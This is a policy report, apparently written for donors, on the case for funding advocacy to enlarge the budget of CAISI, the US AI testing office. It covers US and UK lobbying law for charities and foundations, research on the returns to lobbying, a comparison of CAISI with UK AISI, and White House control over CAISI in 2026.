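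Another exception covers technical advice that a government body or legislative committee requests in writing. The request has to come from the body itself, so in the examples given in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), neither a phone call from a senator's staff nor a letter from a senator acting alone qualifies. If the House science committee wrote to ask what CAISI should cost, a charity could send an estimate and a recommendation without counting the work as lobbying, as long as every member of the committee could see the reply. If Obernolte asked for the same estimate on his own, the charity would need to rely on the exception for research. Testimony that a charity volunteers counts as lobbying unless another exception covers it.

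The third exception is for self-defence. A charity may lobby freely on legislation that could affect its existence, its legal powers, its tax exemption or the deductibility of gifts to it. The exception doesn't cover lobbying for government funding. In an example from the regulations, a foundation that did contract research for a state asks the appropriations committee to continue the programme, and this counts as ordinary lobbying. The same would apply to a nonprofit that runs tests for CAISI under contract and asks Congress to renew the money.

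### How a private foundation can support a charity that lobbies

A private foundation has no lobbying allowance. Under section 4945 of the tax code, it owes a tax of 20 per cent on any amount it spends on lobbying or earmarks for a grantee's lobbying. A manager who knowingly approves the spending can owe 5 per cent, up to $10,000, according to the IRS. If the foundation doesn't correct the expenditure in time, it owes a further 100 per cent, according to the text of section 4945 in Tax Notes. A foundation that earmarked a $400,000 grant for lobbying would therefore owe $80,000 at first, and another $400,000 if it didn't correct the expenditure in time.

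A foundation can avoid the tax by giving a public charity general support, as long as there is no written or spoken agreement that the charity will use the grant to lobby. The foundation is allowed to know that the charity lobbies. In one of the regulations' examples, a charity that spends more than $7 million a year tells a foundation that it expects to influence legislation, and the foundation owes no tax on the $200,000 it then gives the charity for general purposes. Even if a charity later spends such a grant on lobbying, the foundation normally owes no tax, although the charity still has to stay within its own lobbying limit.

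Under a different rule, a foundation that wants to support a particular project may give up to the amount the charity has budgeted for the project's non-lobbying work. The regulations describe a $200,000 project that includes $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation can give it up to $180,000 without owing tax. If it gives the full $200,000, it has made a taxable expenditure of $20,000.

Suppose a charity plans a $2 million campaign on CAISI's budget, with $1.6 million for research and public education and $400,000 for lobbying. A single foundation could give up to $1.6 million. But the limit applies separately to each foundation's total grants to the project in a given year, so two foundations could give $1 million each and together pay for the whole campaign, including the lobbying. Neither could earmark its money for the lobbying, and the charity would have to spend at least $5 million a year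 in total to be allowed $400,000 of lobbying.

Foundations can rely on the charity's budget unless they have reason to doubt it. In another example, a charity tells a foundation that it will spend $50,000 of a project's $100,000 annual budget on lobbying, but spends $90,000 on it. The foundation's first payment of $40,000 is not taxable. If the foundation knows about the overspending and pays another $40,000 the next year, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, $30,000 of the second payment is taxable.

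These rules limit the foundation's control over lobbying more than they limit the money available for it. The foundation can choose a charity whose plans it likes, but it can't require the charity to lobby for a particular budget increase. In *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change*, the Alliance for Justice says that foundations often forbid public charities to use grants for lobbying, even though federal tax law doesn't require this.

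According to the IRS's *Jointly funded projects*, a foundation may also make a grant on condition that the recipient obtains a matching government appropriation. It could, for example, offer half the cost of an AI testing programme if Congress provides the rest. The foundation can discuss a programme that it funds or may fund jointly with the government, provided that the purpose is to exchange information and it does not press officials on other legislation.

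These lobbying limits don't restrict paying for an expert to work in an agency, because that isn't in itself an attempt to influence legislation. However, separate rules limit who may pay an official.

### Advocacy groups with no lobbying limit

A 501(c)(4) organisation is the simplest choice for an individual donor who wants to pay for a large lobbying campaign and doesn't need a tax deduction. If a deduction saves the donor 35 cents on each dollar, a $2 million gift to a charity costs $1.3 million after tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $2 million.

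A separate 501(c)(4) is a poor choice for groups that depend on private foundations. A foundation has to forbid a 501(c)(4) to use its grant for lobbying, so it can't give the general support it could give a public charity. *Practitioner Perspectives on Using 501(c)(4) Organizations for Charitable Lobbying* (Fei and Gorovitz, 2019) lists dependence on foundations and on donors who expect a deduction as reasons to lobby through a charity. A charity with a $1 million lobbying limit could run a substantial campaign for an office the size of CAISI, so a separate 501(c)(4) makes most sense for groups that have reached their limit or want to advertise heavily.

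### Registration and foreign money

Whether a group must register as a lobbyist depends on the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which uses a different definition from tax law. Under the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a paid employee is a lobbyist if he or she makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 per cent of the working time for a client on lobbying activities over any three months. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register within 45 days if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The dollar thresholds took effect in January 2025 and change every four years, so they apply throughout 2026.

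The act covers some conversations with the executive branch that tax law leaves out. If a charity's lobbyist asks a White House official to give CAISI a bigger role, that is a lobbying contact even if it doesn't concern legislation. The same request to a senior career official at NIST generally isn't. But the act doesn't require groups to report grassroots lobbying.

The registration must name any outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. A foundation that only gives money therefore doesn't have to be named. If it also helps to choose the lobbyists or design the strategy, it has an active role and must be named if it gives more than $5,000 a quarter. Its involvement may also create evidence that it earmarked its grant.

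Work funded from abroad may also fall under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which matters because much of the AI safety field is British and a UK donor might want to pay for work in Washington. The Act can apply to anyone who tries to influence US officials or the public on policy at the "order" or "request" of a foreign principal. ICNL (2026), a centre that studies nonprofit law, explains that a foreign principal can be an ordinary foreign charity or an individual abroad. Agents must register within ten days, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

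A US group does not become a foreign agent just by receiving a foreign grant. In March 2024 the Justice Department advised a US nonprofit with a grant from a foreign nonprofit that it did not have to register, because it was pursuing its own aims without significant influence from the funder. A group that registers under the Lobbying Disclosure Act for its work on behalf of a foreign charity is also exempt from registering as a foreign agent. That exemption doesn't cover work for a foreign government or political party, so a US group working for the British government could not use it.

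The risk under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is hard to judge because the act is vague and enforcement keeps changing. In February 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal cases to conduct resembling espionage. By September 2026 the Justice Department was asking the public to report unregistered agents. Senator Ted Cruz has asked the department whether the UK-based Centre for the Governance of AI had registered, according to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*. New rules may widen some exemptions, but Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) notes that the department has given no date for them. A US group with a British funder should at least make sure its grant agreement leaves lobbying decisions to the group.

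### What CAISI's own staff may do

Outside groups have to run the campaign for a larger budget themselves, because the Anti-Lobbying Act bars federal agencies from spending appropriated money to influence Congress on legislation or appropriations unless Congress has authorised it. Officials may still answer members' questions and request money through official channels, as NIST did when it asked for an extra $16 million for CAISI. The Justice Department has long interpreted the act as aimed mainly at large campaigns that use public money to urge citizens to lobby Congress, so CAISI's staff can't use the office's budget to organise a letter-writing campaign for more money.

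### Britain

British charities have no fixed percentage limit on lobbying spending. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, allows them to campaign for changes in law or government policy when this supports their charitable purposes. A charity that promotes public safety could press ministers to give UK AISI more money, and could put most of its resources into this for a time. The trustees would need good reason to think this was an effective use of the charity's money.

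The commission's definition of political activity is broader than the American definition of lobbying. It includes attempts to change the decisions of government departments and other public bodies, so requests to ministers count as well as requests to Parliament. A charity can't make political activity its only continuing activity, and it must not support a political party. An organisation that existed solely to win a larger budget for UK AISI would have a political purpose and could not be a charity.

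## What does research find about the return on lobbying for public money?

Published estimates of the return on a dollar of lobbying range from almost nothing to $220. The AI coalition has run too few budget campaigns for researchers to estimate its return, so a donor has to learn from other groups. The closest parallel is patients' groups, which are mostly charities and ask Congress to make a federal science agency spend more on one subject.

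### Disease groups and medical research

The sociologist Rachel Kahn Best found in a 2012 article that diseases with strong advocacy organisations gained millions of dollars more in federal research funding than other diseases. The University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded* summarises the article. Best followed 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. For each one, she collected data on deaths, research spending by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Defense Department, the finances of the nonprofits involved, and the congressional hearings at which advocates testified. The number of large US nonprofits campaigning on particular diseases grew from about 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 by 2003.

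Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding* reports Best's estimate that each $1,000 groups spent on lobbying for a disease was associated with $25,000 more in spending on it by the two agencies the next year. That return of $25 per dollar is a correlation. Best adjusted for the number of people each disease killed, but a promising discovery could attract both lobbyists and research money, in which case some of the $25 would have come without any lobbying.

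It also matters whether the money was new or came from other diseases. The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) described the competition for funding as close to zero-sum. Diseases that mainly affect women, such as cervical cancer, or Black Americans, such as sickle cell anaemia, lost the most. Breast cancer, which has a very well organised lobby, was the exception. If every dollar for one disease came from another, lobbyists could report a return of $25 while medical research as a whole gained nothing.

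Best's other work points to a milder conclusion. In her dissertation, *Illnesses as Interests*, she found that lobbying moved money away from the diseases of women and minorities, but also that one group's gains tended to spill over to other diseases. In *Budget Battles*, Best (2019) adds that disease campaigns were most successful when the NIH's budget was growing, and that during those years medical research won federal money over more controversial programmes. So the advocates changed how the NIH divided its budget and probably helped to enlarge it. Best cautioned in 2012 that she had studied years of rapid growth, and that groups might compete harder once the growth stopped.

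Some of these groups' achievements can't be measured in dollars. In the 1980s the breast cancer advocate Rose Kushner pointed out that the NIH was spending about $11,000 per AIDS patient and $400 per breast cancer patient. Other groups took up "dollars per death" as a test of fairness, and Congress pressed the NIH to apply it. Best found that funding followed mortality more closely over time, even though NIH officials preferred to set priorities on scientific grounds.

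*Can Private Money Buy Public Science* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) looks more closely at how the lobbying works. Hegde and Sampat studied 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and about 50 groups that had reported lobbying on research into at least one of them. They compared each disease with itself in other years, controlling for lasting differences between diseases, such as how frightening they are, and for changes that affected all diseases in the same year.

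When groups spent more on lobbying for a disease, the appropriations committees mentioned it more often in the reports that accompany spending bills. In these mentions, known as soft earmarks, the committees urge the NIH to support research on a subject but don't legally oblige it to. Each soft earmark was followed the next year by a rise of roughly 18 per cent in the grants that the NIH solicits on topics of its own choosing. The rise across all new grants was only about 5 or 6 per cent, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. There was no clear effect on projects that scientists proposed themselves. After Hegde and Sampat accounted for the earmarks, lobbying had no measurable effect of its own, so the groups seem to have influenced the NIH through Congress.

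NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect of lobbying at 3 to 15 per cent of the NIH's new spending on rare diseases. Those diseases receive less than a third of all NIH grants, so even 15 per cent of their share is less than 5 per cent of the agency's grants. Lobbying worked best when scientists had just made an advance against the disease or when deaths from it were rising.

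Disease groups can also get a law passed without the money they sought. *Advocacy's Power and the Disease Olympics* (Hughes, 2013) describes how the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network sought a bill that would have directed $888 million over five years to that one cancer. Representative Anna Eshoo introduced it in 2008, 2009 and 2011. When it came close to passing in 2012, scientists objected that Congress was overriding the NIH's judgement. The sponsors removed the money and widened the bill to cover other hard-to-treat cancers, and the House then passed it unanimously. The campaign would count as a success if measured by laws passed, even though it may have brought in very little money.

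### Universities and the appropriations committees

Universities lobby for ordinary earmarks, in which Congress gives a sum to a named institution. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) estimated the return on this lobbying when such earmarks made up about 10 per cent of federal funding for university research. It used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate differences in lobbying that are unrelated to a university's chances of getting an earmark.

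A university's return depended on whether its senator or representative sat on an appropriations committee. In the 2002 version, the return was about zero for universities without a committee member. Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005) reports later estimates, based on data from 1997 to 1999, of $1.56 in earmarks per dollar of lobbying without a member and more than $4.50 with one. In the final version, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) concluded that universities without a member "may receive some benefit". The advantage of having a committee member was more robust to changes in method than the estimated return for universities without one. Universities' fortunes also tended to rise when a senator from their state joined the committee and fall when one left.

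According to Lab Manager's *Politics Can Influence Who Receives Coveted NIH Research Grants*, Hegde and his colleague David Mowery found that members of Congress steer billions of dollars to their home states even at the NIH, where scientists review the applications.

De Figueiredo and Silverman could not rule out that universities with a member on an appropriations committee lobbied up to the point where one more dollar brought in just one more dollar. If so, a high average return is a poor guide to what adding money to an existing campaign would bring in, because the first meetings with a friendly appropriator produce most of the return. However, most universities with a member on a committee did not lobby at all.

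### A tax break worth $220 per dollar

*Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, reports the highest return, $220 for each dollar spent on lobbying. In 2004 Congress let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of no more than 5.25 per cent instead of the usual 35 per cent. The companies that lobbied for this spent about $283 million and saved about $62 billion. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.5 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

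The study measures the benefit unusually well, since companies disclosed how much they had brought home under the new rate. *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (Perry, 2009) quotes a passage from the paper that calls tax law perhaps the only kind of legislation that allows such a measurement. The study provides much weaker evidence of what lobbying caused. About 30 per cent of the repatriated money in the sample belonged to companies that paid the same low rate without having lobbied. The estimated return also seems to be based on the assumption that the companies would otherwise have brought all the money home and paid the full rate, when many would probably have left it abroad.

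Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knew whether this return was typical. His co-author Raquel Alexander had expected a lower figure and told WFIT (2012) that she had checked her calculations twenty times. WFIT also reported that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

### A random sample of campaigns

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew 98 issues at random from those on which people were lobbying the federal government, rather than choosing famous victories. They followed the issues from 1999 to 2002, under both Clinton and Bush. They grouped participants who wanted the same result into "sides", of which Baumgartner (2008), *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*, counts 214. They then added up each side's resources, which included budgets, staff, members, hired lobbyists and campaign contributions, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth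 Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*.

Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Where policy did change, the side with more money did not reliably win. One reason is that each side usually included both rich and poor organisations, as the original team and Madeline Pfaff explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. A citizens' group might be allied with a large company, so resources were more even between the two sides than between individual organisations. Pfaff and the team have re-examined the same 98 issues to see whether the winners kept what they won and whether business groups have since gained an advantage.

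Money still assures a group a place in Washington politics, according to the Cato Institute's review of the book, which also notes that the problems of the poor hardly appeared on the agenda. A study of issues that already have lobbyists can't measure the value of getting an issue onto the agenda. CAISI is well past that stage, with a budget line, a bill and support in both parties, so a new gift would pay for later work, where extra money seems to matter least.

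### Why the estimates differ so much

These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Baumgartner and colleagues looked at how often campaigns win and whether richer ones win more. The other researchers looked at how much money followed the lobbying. A group that usually fails can still earn a high average return if its rare wins are large enough.

The choice of cases accounts for much of the rest. Alexander and her co-authors picked a tax break that Congress had passed. If companies had spent the same amount on each of nine other tax breaks that Congress rejected, their return across all ten would be $22 per dollar, but a researcher who looked only at the one that passed would still report $220.

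Lobbyists also choose their cases, and they prefer proposals that already have a good chance because their clients want results. Hegde and Sampat found that groups spent more on lobbying for a disease after deaths from it had risen. They could adjust for deaths, which are publicly recorded, more easily than for a committee chair's sister falling ill, which might attract both lobbyists and money. This bias usually makes lobbying look more effective than it is. The opposite can happen when groups spend most heavily to stop a cut, since a successful defence leaves the budget unchanged and the lobbying appears to have failed.

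A tax break is also easier to win and keep than a budget line. Once the 2004 law had passed, companies could claim their savings without asking Congress again, whereas a science agency needs a new appropriation every year. The estimates for disease research and university earmarks are therefore a better guide for an AI office than the $220 estimate for the tax break.

### Who gets the credit?

Organisations rarely lobby for budgets alone. The Ad Hoc Group for Medical Research's (2026) request on the NIH's fiscal 2027 budget had 552 signatories. If Congress agrees to it, each signatory can tell its donors that it helped to win the whole sum, and adding up those claims would count the same money 552 times.

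The estimated return also depends on which budget is used for comparison. In 2025 the administration proposed to cut the NIH by nearly 40 per cent, but a House subcommittee approved $46.9 billion, slightly more in the base budget than the year before. The advocacy group Research!America announced this to its supporters under the heading *Advocacy Works*, and said that members of Congress and their staff had confirmed that advocacy works. The advocates' apparent gain is a small increase when measured against the previous budget, and more than a third of the agency's funding when measured against the president's proposal. Neither comparison shows what Congress would have done without the advocacy. The AI coalition's claim to have protected CAISI in fiscal 2026 has the same problem.

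Political scientists Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that better statistics won't solve the problem of evaluating advocacy. Opponents adapt to a campaign, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. The Tamarack Institute's *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* lists another of their reasons, that accidents and larger political forces matter as much as anything the organisation does. A capable group can lose because of an election result, and Congress may pass what an ineffective group wanted for reasons unrelated to its work. Teles and Schmitt call evaluation "trained judgment" and advise funders to assess an organisation as a whole, over many years, rather than one campaign at a time.

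In *how to evaluate advocacy*, Levine admires the article giving this advice but notes that it contains few data or citations and rests mainly on experience. A donor who relies on judgement alone can also keep excusing a group that never wins anything. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review offers a compromise, a checklist of nine conditions that a funder can score before making a grant. These include effective champions and favourable timing. CAISI's campaign would score well on champions, but its timing is harder to judge while the 2027 budget is unsettled.

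### How far the results apply to a small AI office

The work on rare diseases is the most applicable to AI safety budgets, because CAISI's "up to $10 million" comes from the same kind of text as a soft earmark. In NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014), Hegde explains that the NIH follows such text because it depends on the appropriators for its funding and so has to pay attention to what they want. NIST also depends on appropriators for its funding, so it has the same reason to follow such text.

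A group that persuades committee staff to improve the wording of a spending bill may gain nothing if Congress passes a stopgap instead, as it did for fiscal 2025.

The NIH also had far more money to redirect. It was spending nearly $30 billion a year, so officials could satisfy a committee by inviting applications on a neglected disease without seriously harming other work. NIST's whole AI programme has $56 million. Best found that disease groups did well in years when budgets were growing, whereas NIST's laboratory budget is shrinking. If CAISI gains $10 million and other NIST laboratories lose $10 million, the donor has to consider what those laboratories would have done with the money. Some of them may do work that CAISI relies on.

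Multiplying the cost of a planned AI campaign by Best's $25 would give an unreliable estimate of its return, because the return depends heavily on the size of the budget at stake. Persuading Congress to add $5 million perhaps takes as many meetings as persuading it to add $100 million. Disease lobbies added 3 to 15 per cent to rare-disease research, and the same percentage increase in CAISI's $10 million budget would be $300,000 to $1.5 million a year, enough for four technical employees at most. CAISI could do better, because a small budget can double more easily than a large one, but doubling would need a reason beyond ordinary lobbying.

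The university study supports focusing lobbying on the few legislators who write the spending bill, and watching who joins and leaves the committees in January. But it probably overstates how much a friendly appropriator would do for CAISI. A senator who wins an earmark for a university back home can take credit for the new building, while an AI testing office employs few people and most of its benefits go to the country as a whole.

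CAISI also has no patients to lobby for it. In *Taking Stock*, a recent review of research on NIH funding, Sampat retells a story about the agency's microbiology institute, in which a congressman supposedly asked, "Whoever died of microbiology?" In 1955 Congress renamed it the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which legislators and disease advocates expected to help its finances. Measuring what AI models can do is a similarly technical service, and few voters would see themselves as benefiting from it.

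An AI incident could make lobbying for AI safety budgets more effective, much as a rise in deaths did for disease lobbying. A group that already has a costed proposal and knows the committee's staff could then win more funding in a month than in the previous three years.

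## What does a larger public budget buy, and what does it not?

If a campaign raised CAISI's budget to $80–90 million a year, the office would have about as much money as UK AISI. It could hire several times as many people and test models more thoroughly. But it would still depend on the White House for its choice of director, its freedom to publish and its role in decisions about new models.

### CAISI and UK AISI compared

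AP put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer wrote in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ because AP counted only CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer used about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million Technology Modernization Fund loan spread over two years. They roughly agree about UK AISI's budget, which would be about $80 million by AP's ratio and almost $90 million by Transformer's.

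| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget, 2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff, 2026 | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Top advertised salary for most technical staff, 2025 | $195,200 | £145,000 (about $190,000) |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, including tests before release | Voluntary agreements, including tests before release |
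| Findings | Public reports on Chinese models until June 2026 | Several vulnerabilities listed in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents |
| Influence | Small part in decisions on new models | Works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre |

UK AISI has up to twice as much money per employee, but it doesn't pay much higher salaries. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and the top of that range was worth about the same as the top of NIST's. The institute also pays for computing and for research by outside teams, which probably accounts for much of the difference in money per employee.

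CAISI has better access to models than one would expect from its budget. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what the models could do without them. CAISI can also test models in classified settings with experts from other agencies. More money would mostly help it use this access more fully.

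OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. Money probably explains part of this, since getting around a model's safeguards can take many attempts. But the companies decide what to put in these documents, and CAISI may have reported problems to them privately.

### How Britain paid for its institute

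Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government said it would maintain the institute's 2024–25 funding level for the rest of the decade, subject to later spending reviews. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute.

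This early money let UK AISI grow so much larger than CAISI, but it probably doesn't explain the institute's influence. Sunak had a personal interest in AI safety and gave the taskforce both a large budget and access to his office. If the money and the influence both came from his interest, a donor can't assume that raising CAISI's budget would give it similar influence.

UK AISI has since kept its close ties to government. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. According to Transformer, the United States may not be able to copy this arrangement because its government works differently.

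British ministers also changed the institute's priorities when they renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025).

### What federal pay rules allow

A larger appropriation doesn't raise the legal limits on federal pay. For most staff, salary plus the supplement for local living costs can't exceed the salary at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. In 2025 that limit was $195,200, which was also the top of the pay range in NIST's December 2025 job notice for an AI research scientist. Several special authorities, however, let an agency hire faster or pay more.

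| Authority | What it allows | Limit in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Skipping the usual ranking of applicants when candidates are scarce | No increase in pay |
| Recruitment bonus | Normally up to 25% of salary for each year the recruit agrees to stay, for up to four years | $250,600 in total pay a year |
| Senior scientific post | A higher salary for a specialist researcher | $207,500, or $225,700 at agencies with a certified appraisal system |
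| Critical pay | A higher salary for a post that needs exceptional expertise, with approval from the government's personnel office | $250,600, or more if the president agrees |

An engineer on $195,200 with the full 25 per cent bonus would earn $244,000 a year. Even $250,600, the most that critical pay allows without the president's approval, is about $44,000 below the minimum OpenAI advertises for comparable work and about $69,000 below Anthropic's.

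A larger budget would still help with pay, because the office has to cover bonuses and higher salaries itself. With $10 million a year, CAISI can afford few of them. It also needs Congress or the personnel office to allow exceptions. A Senate bill introduced in February 2026 by two Democrats and two Republicans would widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would also require audits of temporary fellows.

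IFP cites a Government Accountability Office finding that NIST faces stiff competition and is getting fewer applications for highly specialised jobs. However, UK AISI has recruited more than three times as many people as CAISI at similar salaries, even though Google DeepMind is based in the same city. UK AISI's salaries are more competitive locally because British technology companies generally pay less than those in San Francisco. Even so, UK AISI's success in recruiting suggests that CAISI could hire more good people at current pay rates if it had money for more posts.

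### Political control over CAISI

In December 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, the US institute had supporters in both parties. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Bloomberg Government that the institute might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across government (*Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, 2024).

Two months later, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer explains that the administration was targeting people on probation, which usually lasts a federal employee's first year. Most of the AI institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already announced she was leaving.

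The institute survived, but a larger budget could expose it to the same risk again. If Congress funds the 34 new posts that NIST has requested for CAISI, the recruits will probably be the easiest staff in the office to dismiss during their first year.

When the administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The change seems to have affected the office's stated purpose more than its daily work. Obernolte told a hearing in January 2026 that the office had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, according to MeriTalk.

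In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the administration had declared it a security risk. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else.

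Many of the people best qualified to test advanced models have worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. If the White House rejects candidates because of a former employer, as in the Post's version, CAISI can't solve its recruitment problem by offering higher salaries.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), although the department's April announcement had simply called him the "next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

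By then the White House had also restricted what CAISI could publish. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal also reported that some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

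A detailed report on a model's abilities could help attackers, which is a reasonable argument for keeping some results secret. The Journal linked the decision to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But CAISI had also published evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek, and those evaluations warned American businesses about security weaknesses.

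Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June to defend this work (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible. AP reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing its reports on particular models.

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, according to a Commerce official.

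Critics told AP that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could raise the office's profile and perhaps its budget. UK AISI benefits from its closeness to the prime minister, so closeness to political leaders isn't necessarily harmful. The greater danger is that outsiders can't see CAISI's assessments, so they couldn't easily tell whether officials had weakened one.

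A larger budget would probably not have prevented any of these decisions. It might have made CAISI a stronger candidate to run the new classified tests, but the NSA already had the security expertise and facilities for them.

### Decisions on new models and the September accord

CAISI also had little influence when the administration decided what to do about Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The Brennan Center (2026) called the resulting ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 chaotic. Transformer cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, none of whom worked for CAISI or NIST.

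Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But it was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the models. Wiles had not usually dealt with AI policy day to day. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she listened to Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. CAISI was also not directly involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

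On 29 September, Trump and several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies mainly on the companies and their auditors. The companies agreed to use "independent auditors" to check whether their systems work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

The new Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, coordinates the administration's AI work and reports directly to Trump and Wiles. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other members as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's research chief. Trump named nobody from the Commerce Department or NIST.

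On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They will also aim to have independent board members review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these steps requires CAISI to do anything.

CAISI still has a part in the government's separate plan to test models before release. Under the June executive order, companies can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days in advance. But the accord makes the purpose of those tests less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies also run their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

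CAISI could check the auditors' work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety still rest on tests run by AI companies or by evaluators the companies choose. CAISI would need more staff to review those tests, but it would also need someone in government to give it the job and make the companies cooperate.

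### What a statute could protect

Congress could make CAISI harder to abolish by establishing it in law. The Commerce Department created the office, so a future administration can close it without asking Congress. If a statute required the office to exist and listed its duties, only Congress could change that. Obernolte argued at the January hearing that it is unhealthy for each administration to set up a new agency. Transformer adds that greater stability might help CAISI attract talent.

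But an administration that supports such a law may still want the office to do different work. Kratsios told the same hearing that codifying CAISI was important, but that it should focus on AI standards, which he said is what NIST does best. Under a broadly worded law, he could assign most of the staff to standards and leave few to test for dangerous abilities. The White House could also leave the director's post vacant, reject candidates it distrusts or ignore the office's findings.

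A more specific law could prevent some of this by requiring CAISI to publish its assessments, except for dangerous details, or to send them to Congress. It could also require officials to consult CAISI before restricting a model. A campaign that wants CAISI to have influence should ask for these requirements as well as money, though each one would give the administration another reason to oppose the bill.

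Some members of Congress are considering larger changes. One section of the draft by Obernolte and Trahan would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license and oversee the organisations that audit AI companies. Companies would have to use a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

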